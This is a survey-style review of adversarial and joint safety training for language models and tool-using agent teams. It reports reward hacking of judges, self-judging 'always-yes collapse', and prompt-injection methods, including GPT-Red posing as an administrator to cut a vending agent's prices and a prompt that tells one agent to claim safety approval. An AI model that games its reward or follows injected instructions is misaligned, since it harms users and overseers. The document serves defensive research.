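| Judge in training | ASR on HarmBench (%) | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) | ASR on DAN (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |

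With separate scores, the defender was less safe and gave worse chat answers, yet both attacker and defender appeared to earn higher rewards on the validation prompts. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking. They also note that different judges produced the two sets of validation rewards, so the higher rewards are weak evidence. They suggest that a better-designed scoring judge might reduce the problem, and they do not claim that comparison is always better.

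Separate scores may also contain less information than comparisons. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on programming and mathematics problems, where they could check which solutions were correct. A model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, then chose one by scoring each solution from 1 to 10 or by comparing them in pairs. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, comparison raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 66.1 to 73.3 per cent. On one problem, another model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only four were correct, and chose one that was too slow. If AdvGame's scoring judge often gives both answers the same high score, its scores can't show the defender which is better, even if neither model is exploiting the judge.

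Comparison has its own weakness because one answer always wins, so training favours one even when both are harmful. A judge that misses the harm in instructions worded as a warning may also prefer those instructions to a refusal when it compares the two.

Asking the judge several narrow questions can also make its scores more reliable. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instruction-following, not safety. A prompt might require exactly three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", and the judge checks each requirement separately. The reward is the share of requirements that the answer meets. GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 47.7 per cent of fully correct answers when it judged them whole, but it recognised 87.3 per cent of met requirements when it checked them one at a time.

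If the judge's errors on K requirements are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K), so a longer checklist gives a steadier reward. But averaging only reduces random errors, and the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly accepted 28.3 per cent of unmet requirements. Training with this judge still raised a model's IFEval score from 73.9 to 84.2 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for training with an exact rule-based checker.

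### Testing Self-RedTeam under other judges

Liu and colleagues give three arguments that Self-RedTeam's gains are real and do not come from exploiting WildGuard, its training judge.

The most convincing one comes from a change of judge. They trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard. They reason that if the original model had learned to exploit WildGuard, a model trained with a different judge should do worse on WildGuard's tests. The new model beat the original on 8 of 11 safety and compliance measures, and its ASR on WildJailbreak was 44.1 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent for the original. It never got a reward from WildGuard, so it couldn't have learned to exploit errors that only WildGuard makes. However, it may have learned to exploit errors that both classifiers share. It also complied with slightly fewer harmless prompts on both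 WildJailbreak and XSTest, so more frequent refusal may explain part of the difference.

Their next argument relies on attacks that adapt to the defender. A HarmBench classifier judged two of these attacks, and GPT-4o judged the third, X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns. ASR fell for all three attacks on each of three Qwen models, by an average of 31 per cent of the starting rate. This is good evidence that some of the improvement is real. The X-Teaming result is less precise because the test used only 50 harmful requests, so Qwen2.5-7B's drop from 88 to 80 per cent amounts to four requests. These tests also can't show whether WildGuard exaggerated the gains, because the other judges scored different attacks.

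Paulus and colleagues tested the released Qwen2.5-7B model on four of the original paper's benchmarks with GPT-4o as judge, which allows a closer comparison.

| Benchmark | ASR in the original paper (%) | Relative reduction (%) | ASR with GPT-4o as judge (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 42 | 31.6 → 16.8 | 47 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 41 | 38.6 → 22.0 | 43 |
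| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 43 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 41 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 43 | 36.3 → 36.3 | 0 |

The relative reductions are similar on three of the four benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of real improvement than any argument in the original paper. But the improvement disappears on DAN.

Liu and colleagues' remaining argument is that Self-RedTeam improves results on XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, and that these benchmarks rely on their own predefined labels rather than on a classifier like WildGuard. Such labels can show whether a prompt is harmful, but the model's answer still has to be judged as harmful or as a refusal. An appendix to the paper describes sending the first 512 tokens of each answer to a "harmfulness or refusal classifier". Some results also got worse. Llama-3.1-8B's score on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1 to 95.8 per cent, and the abliterated Llama's compliance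 on XSTest fell from 98.8 to 92.0. This argument therefore adds little to the other two.

The choice of judge matters more for defenders with very low attack success rates. DACE's rate on WildJailbreak rose to 25.7 per cent when Yu and colleagues used a judge other than Qwen3Guard, although their training had also penalised answers that Qwen3Guard labelled merely "controversial". MAGIC showed a similar gap between judges.

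This matches the invented example, because training removes the harmful answers that its own judge detects and leaves those that only another judge would detect. A stricter second judge could also cause some of the gap, if the trained model gives more borderline answers. Either way, DACE's improvement is large. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B's ASR on WildJailbreak is between 70 and 86 per cent, depending on the judge, which is far above 25.7 per cent.

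### Judges that learn with the model

A fixed judge has the same blind spots throughout training, while a judge that also learns might correct them. Using one model as both writer and judge saves memory, but the model can then increase its reward by judging more leniently. Soft-SVeRL and V1 both train one model in both roles, though for general tasks and reasoning, not for safety.

#### A judge that approves everything

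In the self-judging version of Soft-SVeRL, the weights θ determine both the answers and their scores. The gradient of the average reward therefore has two terms:

∇ E[ R_θ(y) ] = E[ R_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇ R_θ(y) ]

- π_θ(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y.
- R_θ(y) is the score it gives that answer.

The left-hand term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The right-hand term raises the scores of answers the model already writes, without improving the answers. It is zero when the judge is separate and fixed.

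When Dash and colleagues trained a model this way without safeguards, its score on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 training steps. They call this "always-yes collapse", because the judge ends up approving almost every answer. In safety training, the equivalent would be a judge that labels everything safe.

They use two stabilisers to prevent it:

- **Practice for the judge.** The model also trains on judging examples. Some have known labels, and others are its own recent answers, which it labels by repeated voting. With eight votes on a requirement, six or more approvals make a positive example and three or fewer make a negative one. The program discards the rest.
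- **A penalty for leniency.** If an answer fails at least one requirement in the voting, the model loses reward for every vote that approved any part of that answer.

When the judge confidently but wrongly approves an answer on every requirement, the penalty doesn't apply and the voting turns the answer into a set of positive examples. Only the examples with known labels can counteract this error, so the method still needs some reliable judgements from outside.

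With both stabilisers, the best version reached 77.0 per cent on IFEval after 100 steps, a gain of about three percentage points. Training for 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge produced a gain of 8.5 points. The stabilisers prevented a collapse over 100 steps, but the run that collapsed lasted 400, so it is unclear whether they would prevent one for that long.

#### Solutions that are easy to judge

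V1's training method also uses one model in both roles, but test cases determine the rewards. The model writes programs and earns 1 for each program that passes all its tests. It also compares pairs of its programs and gives each a score v between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward for judging a pair is

r = ½ · Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only programs for which |v − y| ≤ 0.2

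The limit of 0.2 discourages the judge from giving every program a score of 0.5. If a program is equally likely to be right or wrong, a score of 0.5 gets no reward with the limit, but without it would get the same average reward as a guess of 0 or 1.

Singh and colleagues describe another failure, the "empty solution loop". An empty program is easy to recognise as wrong, so if the model writes two of them and scores both at 0, it earns the full reward for judging. It gets no reward for the programs themselves, but training adds the two rewards together, so the model can still gain by writing programs that are easy to judge. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. WaltzRL avoids the problem by rewarding its two agents separately.

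On all three benchmarks, V1's models solved more problems on the first attempt than models trained with ordinary RL, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points. Both methods generated eight outputs per problem. Ordinary RL used all eight for programs, while V1 used four for programs and four for comparisons. Comparing the model's current programs also worked better than comparing programs that the starting model had written in advance, which suggests that a judge benefits from learning alongside the model it judges. But V1 could check every verdict by running the programs, and safety training has no equally reliable test of whether an answer is harmful.

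## Joint safety training for agents that use tools and work in teams

Many agents now use tools, which are programs that a language model can call to search the web, send email, run code or make payments. The agent calls a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and continues until it has finished the task. A judge of chat answers has to decide whether a text is harmful, but when a model can act, a program can sometimes check for harm directly, for example by looking up whether money left an account. By then the harm has already happened, perhaps before anyone reads the model's answer.

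An attacker can put text in any tool result. Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model follow untrusted instructions against the wishes of its user or developer. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, distinguish two forms. In direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the user may not know.

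An attack can succeed even if the agent's final answer looks harmless. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that a guard that reads only final answers will miss an attack that changes which tools an agent uses. In a team, one agent may also copy an account number from an untrusted document and pass it to a second agent, which makes the payment without knowing where the number came from.

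An agent that encounters an indirect injection should usually ignore the injected instruction and finish the task rather than refuse, because the user asked for something legitimate. Researchers therefore record both whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. Both can happen in the same run, as when an agent buys what the user wanted and also sends the user's one-time password to an attacker.

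### An attacker that writes the whole task

Attackers for chat models only rewrite prompts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, train an attacker that writes everything the defender will encounter, so the tasks change as the attacker learns. Both models start from Qwen3-8B. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program gives the attacker a seed, which describes a scenario, an intent and the environment. Half of the 12,000 seeds are harmful.
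2. The attacker writes several tasks from the seed. Each consists of a user request, descriptions of the tools, and the results that the tools will return.
3. The defender attempts each task several times.
4. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, decides whether each attempt was safe and whether it met the legitimate part of the request.
5. GRPO updates both models.

The attacker can put the attack in any part of the task. Besides both forms of prompt injection, it can use misleading tool descriptions, misinformation, harmful uses of tools, and ordinary jailbreaks. An untrained model can't reliably write tasks whose parts fit together, so the attacker first learns from about 20,000 examples, half of them adversarial.

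The defender gets +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for usefulness, and the attacker gets the negative of the defender's average over all attempts at a task. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns the defender both points. If only part of it is harmful, the defender earns 0 for refusing everything and also 0 for completing the task while doing what the attacker wanted, although the second outcome is much worse for most users.

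This attacker does best when every attempt fails, but then all the defender's rewards are the same and GRPO has nothing to teach it. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each task by how much the defender's results vary:

w = 1 + λ · (σ − σ̄) / (largest |σ − σ̄| among the tasks from the same seed)

- σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task.
- σ̄ is the average of σ over the tasks from the same seed.
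- λ controls how far the weights can move from 1.

The program multiplies both models' updates by w. By these formulas, the weighting steers the attacker towards useful tasks mainly when the defender already does well. For example, with λ = 0.5, one seed might produce a task the defender always fails and another it solves half the time. Their weights are 0.5 and 1.5. The task the defender always fails is the better attack, so after normalisation the attacker's advantages are +1 and −1. Weighting changes them to +0.5 and −1.5, which pushes the attacker away from the useful, half-solved task harder than before. If the defender instead always solved the first task, the half-solved one would be the better attack, and the weight would strengthen the push towards it.

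The table compares the trained defender with three alternatives. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier from Meta that filters suspicious tool outputs. "Fixed attacker" means that the attacker kept writing new tasks but only the defender learned.

| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | With Prompt Guard 2 | Fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on Agent-SafetyBench (%) | 49.11 | 44.13 | 31.01 | 17.84 |
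| ASR on MCP Security Bench (%) | 60.43 | 59.02 | 38.64 | 31.25 |
| ASR on AgentDojo (%) | 22.20 | 16.44 | 6.71 | 6.18 |
| Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo (%) | 53.64 | 47.35 | 61.43 | 66.52 |
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 50.37 | 54.67 | 30.00 | 6.53 |

A learning attacker helps on all of these tests, though it barely improves the ASR on AgentDojo. The comparison with a fixed attacker also includes the effect of the weighting. Without the weighting, joint training reached an ASR of 22.91 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench, so the learning attacker accounts for about 8 points of the 13-point reduction and the weighting for the other 5. Weighting only the attacker's updates lowered the ASR further, to 14.13 per cent, but made the defender worse at general tasks.

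Wang and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, on 100 seeds held out of training. Against the untrained defender, the attacker succeeded 55.81 per cent of the time before joint training and 92.59 per cent after it. Joint training improved the defender too, but the final attacker still succeeded against the final defender 49.82 per cent of the time. By contrast, the final attacker in MAGIC, the chat system from an overlapping group of researchers, could rarely beat its own defender. AgentSafeEvo's attacker is also dangerous to models it did not train against. Its success rate rose from 43.7 to 80.7 per cent against Llama-3.3-70B and from 12.3 to 22.5 per cent against GPT-5.

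#### Better at ordinary tasks

AgentSafeEvo's defender also improved on two of three tests of general ability. Its accuracy rose from 30.28 to 43.72 per cent on ALFWorld, which tests planning in simulated households, and from 21.84 to 48.04 per cent on ToolHop, where each step needs the result of an earlier tool call. On BFCL-V3, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, accuracy stayed at about 66 per cent.

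Wang and colleagues suggest that difficult tasks from the attacker teach planning and tool use. The ALFWorld results fit this explanation, since training against the fixed attacker brought almost no improvement there. On ToolHop, however, training against the fixed attacker produced about two thirds of the total gain, raising accuracy to 39.43 per cent. Half of the seeds are harmless and the defender is rewarded for completing tasks, so it gets a lot of ordinary practice with tools. The comparison doesn't include a defender trained only on harmless tasks, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from that practice.

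### Joint training against prompt injection

According to *PIPETTE* (2026), developers commonly defend against prompt injection by training a model on injections that an automated attacker found beforehand. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) introduced ARLAS, an early system that trains the attacker and the model together. According to *AdvSim2Real* (2026), ARLAS trains an attacker and a web agent in a zero-sum game and keeps every earlier version of the attacker, so that the agent also has to resist old attacks.

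*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to attacks that adapt while the agent is working. The attacker can insert text at several fixed points in a task. At each point, it receives the agent's actions so far and its own earlier attempts, but not the agent's private reasoning. Attacks on an untrained agent succeeded 38.75 per cent of the time when the attacker had this full feedback, and 29.57 per cent when the same attacker worked without it.

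Programs, not a judge model, check whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the task. The attacker earns 1 for a success and 0.05 for a well-formed failure. The defender's reward is:

| Result | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | 1 |
| Task not completed, attack failed | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeded, whether or not the agent completed the task | −1 |

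Unlike AgentSafeEvo, CoER gives a compromised agent no credit for finishing the task. It also gives agents a reason to keep trying. If continuing leads to a compromise with probability p and otherwise to success, the average reward is 1 − 2p, which is higher than −0.2 when p is below 60 per cent.

Training has three stages:

1. The attacker learns from 3,995 successful attacks that two stronger models wrote.
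2. Attacker and defender learn together through PPO. Each sometimes faces an earlier version of the other, which works against forgetting much as DACE's replay of old attacks does.
3. The trained attackers attack two strong teacher models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The program keeps runs in which the teacher stayed safe and finished the task, and the defender learns to imitate them. Including some successful runs without an attack, there are 5,760 examples.

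The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on 1,187 tasks with an adaptive attacker, averaged over three evaluations of each trained model. The last column gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without being compromised.

| Defender | Tasks completed without an attacker (%) | ASR (%) | Completed safely under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.92 | 41.31 | 39.60 |
| Trained alone on fixed attacks | 75.58 | 31.03 | 46.70 |
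| Trained with the current attacker | 80.04 | 28.14 | 52.93 |
| Trained with current and past attackers | 79.19 | 25.78 | 54.84 |
| Same, then imitation of teachers | 80.47 | 0.22 | 76.24 |

Joint training lowered ASR by about 5 points more than training the defender alone. Imitation then lowered it by another 25 points, so most of the improvement came from supervised learning. The choice of RL algorithm also mattered more than having an attacker that learns. A defender trained alone on the same data, but with GRPO instead of PPO, had an ASR of 39.82 per cent.

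However, joint training also made imitation work better. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues varied the defender's starting point and the attacks that the teachers faced, but kept the teachers, the number of examples and the number of fine-tuning updates the same. The table gives the resulting ASR.

| Starting point | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained defender | 15.00 | 5.98 |
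| Jointly trained defender | 9.01 | 0.25 |

The attackers were therefore a useful source of training examples, even for a defender that had never trained with them. The benefit of starting from the jointly trained defender is harder to attribute to joint training itself, because that defender had been through a whole RL run that the untrained one had not, and the experiment did not include a defender that had trained alone for as long.

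The near-zero ASR also depends on the attacker. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues froze the finished defender and trained the attacker further, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59 per cent, but that attacker shares the defender's base model and training. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, ASR was 37.4 per cent for the untrained model, 15.8 after joint training and 14.1 after imitation. Joint training produced most of that reduction, although imitation also increased the share of tasks completed safely from 70.39 to 77.13 per cent.

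Low ASR can also mean that an agent is too poor at using its tools to do much for an attacker. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave MAGIC's chat defender these tasks, its ASR was 18.62 per cent, lower than that of their own jointly trained agent before imitation. But MAGIC's defender completed only 25.48 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked it.

#### GPT-Red

OpenAI uses joint training on a much larger scale. Training its attacker, GPT-Red, took about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against a varied group of defenders that are also learning. It can test an attack on the defender and revise it before submitting a final version. Invalid attacks, such as those that change parts of the environment a real attacker could not reach, earn no reward. AgentSafeEvo's reward formula has no such check, so its attacker could earn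 reward by writing impossible tasks.

Wallace and colleagues found that in early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to look for each one's weakness. In smaller experiments, a defender that trained with a learning attacker became more robust than one that faced a frozen attacker, even when the frozen attacker could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red later attacked an agent that ran a real vending machine at OpenAI's office. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents.

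GPT-5.6 then trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated, which is closer to training with a frozen partner than to joint training. In a red-teaming exercise outside training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 per cent. On the hardest attacks and on types of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. Successive GPT models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks.

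### Training every member of a team

In a team, a compromised agent can influence the others through ordinary messages. In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train every agent to resist this influence instead of adding a guard. Their team is a chain of three agents. The first analyses a problem, the second solves it and the third checks the solution. During training, the program picks one agent and inserts attack prompts into its messages and those of every agent after it. The team receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and 0.5 if it is correct, with penalties otherwise. All three agents share one set of weights.

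Evo-MARL's attacker is a program, not a model that learns. It keeps a pool of attack prompts, alters and recombines them at random, and selects the ones that work. After training, the attack success rate against a team of 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models fell from 69 to 48 per cent on HarmBench and from 17 to 13 per cent on MultiJail. The team's score on 100 mathematics problems rose from 43 to 48 per cent. A team of 3-billion-parameter models improved less on HarmBench, where the attack success rate fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

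*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pool with attackers that learn through RL, and gives each agent its own weights. It rewards a defender for its own messages as well as for the team's final answer. Otherwise, an agent that wrote something harmful would still earn the full reward if a teammate removed the harmful text. Training emphasises safety in the first half and correct solutions in the second.

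The program judges each agent by subtracting its group's average reward from its own. Pan and colleagues credit this with more stable training and better cooperation. As written, however, their formula averages over teammates in the same conversation, so if all three defenders earn the same reward, none of them learns anything. The teams did improve, which suggests that the actual program compares rewards across a larger group.

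The experiments used three communication layouts. In a chain, each agent sees only the message before its own. In a tree, two agents talk to each other and a third summarises the result. In the complete layout, every agent talks to every other. The attacks gave one agent a malicious personality, inserted harmful prompts into messages between agents, or altered the user's instructions.

The table compares teams of 7-billion-parameter models. The results for each layout are averaged over seven tests, weighted equally. In the self-checking team, each agent checks its input before answering. In the guarded team, an extra agent reads all messages and corrects malicious ones. The contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point, even if the final answer is safe.

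| Team | Chain: ASR / contagion (%) | Tree: ASR / contagion (%) | Complete: ASR / contagion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5 / 23.1 | 28.4 / 25.8 | 30.8 / 50.3 |
| Self-checking | 13.2 / 14.6 | 22.7 / 23.9 | 22.1 / 41.0 |
| One guard | 4.8 / 5.0 | 6.3 / 12.7 | 8.6 / 33.0 |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1 / 4.6 | 2.8 / 7.4 | 6.3 / 27.0 |

AdvEvo-MARL has the lowest average in every column, but a single guard can also achieve most of the reduction in attack success rate. The guard was better at containing an agent with a malicious personality in the chain layout, where contagion was 2.72 per cent with the guard and 19.14 per cent with AdvEvo-MARL, and in the tree, where it was 12.87 and 24.42 per cent. AdvEvo-MARL did better in the complete layout, with 2.58 per cent against the guard's 17.82 per cent. Pan and colleagues write that their teams keep contagion below 35 per cent in all tests, but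 their results for the complete layout reach 45.22 per cent for the larger model and 50.42 per cent for the smaller one.

Training the agents together worked better than training them separately. Pan and colleagues report a 12 per cent gain in robustness against malicious personalities and up to 4 per cent in task performance. Compared with untrained teams, the larger models became slightly better at mathematics, coding and science questions, while the smaller ones became at most 3 per cent worse. A stronger base model can matter more than the training. In the complete layout, a team of untrained GPT-4o-mini models had an average ASR of only 0.3 per cent. All of these tests measure what the agents write, so they don't show whether the training would prevent harmful actions with real tools.

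### One guard or safety in every member

Pan and colleagues object to a guard mainly because it creates a single point of failure. If an attacker compromises the guard, nothing protects a team whose members never learned to resist attacks. This is plausible, but neither paper attacks a guard to test it, and Evo-MARL includes no guarded team for comparison.

Agents that are each trained for safety can also all miss the same attack. If each of three agents misses 10 per cent of attacks independently, and any one of them can stop an attack, only 0.1 per cent get through, but if all three miss the same attacks, 10 per cent do. Agents that share weights, as in Evo-MARL, probably have much the same weaknesses. AdvEvo-MARL's separate weights may help, but its agents start from similar models and train against the same attackers. A guard built on a different model could catch some of the attacks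 they all miss, so it might work best to combine a guard with safety-trained agents. Pan and colleagues did not test that combination.

A guard uses compute whenever the team works because it has to read messages, and in a complete layout the number of pairs that exchange messages grows from 3 in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten. Safety training adds no compute while the team works, but AdvEvo-MARL has to train a separate model for each member. The guard in its experiments seems to have been an ordinary model instructed to inspect messages. Training that guard, as WaltzRL trains its feedback agent, might take less compute than training the whole team and could close the remaining gap in ASR.

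Replacing one agent also affects the designs differently. The new agent lacks the team's safety training, and its teammates have learned to work with its predecessor. A guard still reads the new agent's messages, but its rules may not suit that agent. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports that a safety layer strict enough for one model blocks too much for another. The method therefore adapts the layer's written policy and code to each model, without changing the model's weights.

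Evo-MARL comes closest to testing what happens when a team member is replaced. Pan and colleagues put an easily jailbroken model at the front of the team and counted only the attacks that had already worked on it. The three trained agents behind it decided one after another whether to agree with its answer. With the smaller models, 48 per cent of the HarmBench attacks still got past all three.

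## Risks of teaching agents to cooperate

In Evo-MARL's test, the new team member was a model that attackers could easily jailbreak. Replacing a team member with a safe model can also cause problems, because agents that train together adapt to each other's habits. Agents trained together may also miss the same attacks, follow each other's bad advice, or cooperate at the expense of the people who use them. Much of the evidence comes from games and mathematics problems, so it mostly shows possible failures of joint safety training rather than ones that have occurred.

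### Habits that suit only one partner

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to show how two good strategies can clash. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. They score 10 every time if both take "on" to mean "cat", or if both take it to mean "dog", but if they use different codes, every guess is wrong.

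A pair that trains together can settle on one code and never learn the other. Suppose Alice then meets a new Bob, who always guesses and has learned the same code as her with probability q. Signalling earns 20q − 10 on average and removing the wall earns 5, so signalling is better only if q is above 75 per cent.

Hayler and colleagues gave this game to current models that had not trained together. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed themselves. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on to signal "cat", which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean "dog", and each model's reasoning described its own code as the usual one.

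Agents in a safety system could develop similar codes. In a hypothetical case, after enough training, the advice "focus on the history" might lead WaltzRL's conversation agent to remove a piece of hacking code, while another model would add a paragraph of history and keep the hacking code. Zhang and colleagues trained their feedback agent for one particular conversation agent and leave feedback agents that work with any partner to future work.

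A pair can also come to depend on an unequal division of labour. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, but working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. When only one works, it receives 0.6 and its idle partner receives 1, and neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. If two idle agents from different pairs are then matched, both receive nothing. WaltzRL guards against one form of this dependence by rewarding draft samples without counting the revision.

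Qu and colleagues' remedy is to train each agent for a partner that may behave somewhat worse than the real one. The agent maximises

U = min over p of [ average reward against p + (1/τ) · KL( p ‖ x ) ]

- x is the partner's actual strategy.
- p is a worse strategy, which an imaginary adversary chooses.
- The KL term limits how far p can move from x.
- τ sets how cautious the agent is. A larger τ gives the adversary more freedom.

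Suppose the partner in the example works 90 per cent of the time. Idling then earns 0.9 on average and working always earns 0.6, so an ordinary agent idles. With τ = 10, idling is worth only 0.23 by this formula, so the agent does better by working.

They tested the method on small Qwen models that debated school mathematics problems in pairs, using τ = 10. When they paired trained agents of different sizes, both agents reached the right answer more often than after ordinary joint training. The gain was 13.7 percentage points in one pairing and between 1.7 and 4.3 in the other five. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained Llama model, the trained agent's own accuracy was 1.6 to 8.4 points higher. Ordinary joint training therefore doesn't prepare agents for new partners as well as this method does. But these results only compare two training methods, so they don't show how much accuracy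 an agent loses when it is moved from its original partner to a new one.

A mismatch may also damage further training. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains one model to write guidance for another that solves tasks. It reports that unsuitable guidance can make the solver perform worse and may distort the experience the solver learns from, so that the guidance and the solver make each other worse. A developer who updates a conversation agent but keeps the old feedback agent could face the same problem.

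Language models trained together may depend on each other less than older RL agents do. WaltzRL's agents communicate in ordinary English, and the KL penalty discourages them from developing a private code. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams at Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older RL agents, by contrast, usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners. The Hanabi result is preliminary, and these models had not trained together, so they had no shared habits that could fail with a new partner.

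Joint training can also teach skills that carry over to new tasks. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained language models to discuss problems over several turns. Models trained on questions about whether one statement follows from another solved 72.0 per cent of a set of mathematics problems after three turns, compared with 64.0 per cent for untrained models. The trained models were working with each other, so the result does not show that their skills carry over to new partners.

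Who an agent is paired with matters most when different organisations own the agents. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that joint training assumes a fixed team, and argues that cooperation with unfamiliar partners is the more pressing need. One easy remedy is to give all agents the same written principles for coordination. When Hayler and colleagues did this, the models in the cat-and-dog game consistently chose the safe option and earned 5 points. For WaltzRL, a direct test would pair the trained feedback agent with a different conversation agent and compare it with an untrained feedback agent in the same role.

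### One attack that fools both agents

Zhang and colleagues argue that deploying two agents forces an attacker to jailbreak both. How much protection this gives depends on whether the agents fail on the same attacks. WaltzRL's two agents start from the same Llama model, learn from the same judge's labels, and read the same user prompt.

Let a be the share of attacks that produce a harmful draft, and b the share that would make the feedback agent overlook the harm. The share that defeats both is

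P(both fail) = a · b + ρ · √( a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are independent and, when a and b are equal, 1 if both agents fail on exactly the same attacks.

| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if each fails on 10% of attacks | Both fail, if each fails on 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
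| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated judges gives nearly the same number, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.46.

At this correlation, adding a second agent still reduces failures from 10 to 2.9 per cent. But a developer who assumed that the agents fail independently would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of almost three. As the individual agents become safer, the estimate is too low by a larger factor, which reaches 22 if each agent fails on only 1 per cent of attacks.

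WaltzRL's correlation could be higher than 0.21. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are more accurate. But WaltzRL's agents do different jobs. The feedback agent is given a finished draft, a long list of forbidden content, and room to reason, so it may detect harm in an answer that the same model would have written.

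A copy of the same model seems to catch some of this harm but far from all of it. Adding the untrained feedback agent lowered average ASR from 26.5 to 13.4 per cent, so about half as many harmful answers reached the user. These figures don't measure ρ, because a harmful answer can also reach the user when the feedback agent notices the problem but the conversation agent fails to fix it.

After training, the feedback agent's flags matched the judge's labels for 70.1 per cent of drafts on WildJailbreak and 60.6 per cent on OR-Bench. ρ can't be calculated from these figures either, because they don't separate false alarms from missed dangers. Shared blind spots are therefore likely in WaltzRL, but their size is unknown.

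A real attacker also searches for prompts that work. If 1 per cent of attacks defeat both agents, an attacker who tries 1,000 different ones will find about ten that succeed. The attacker can also target both agents with a single prompt, for example by asking the conversation agent to state in its answer that a safety team has approved it. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed prompts, and acknowledge that attacks that adapt to the system are stronger. The paper they cite for their claim about jailbreaking both agents describes a method for attacking guard models.

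Using a different base model for the feedback agent may be a weaker precaution than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and specialised decision models grade against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and unclear criteria, but its data can't distinguish between them.

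Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. For a pair like WaltzRL, people could label a sample of drafts and record how often the feedback agent misses the harmful ones. The sample would need to include drafts the feedback agent approved as well as those it flagged, because all shared failures are among the approved drafts.

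### Advice that the conversation agent should ignore

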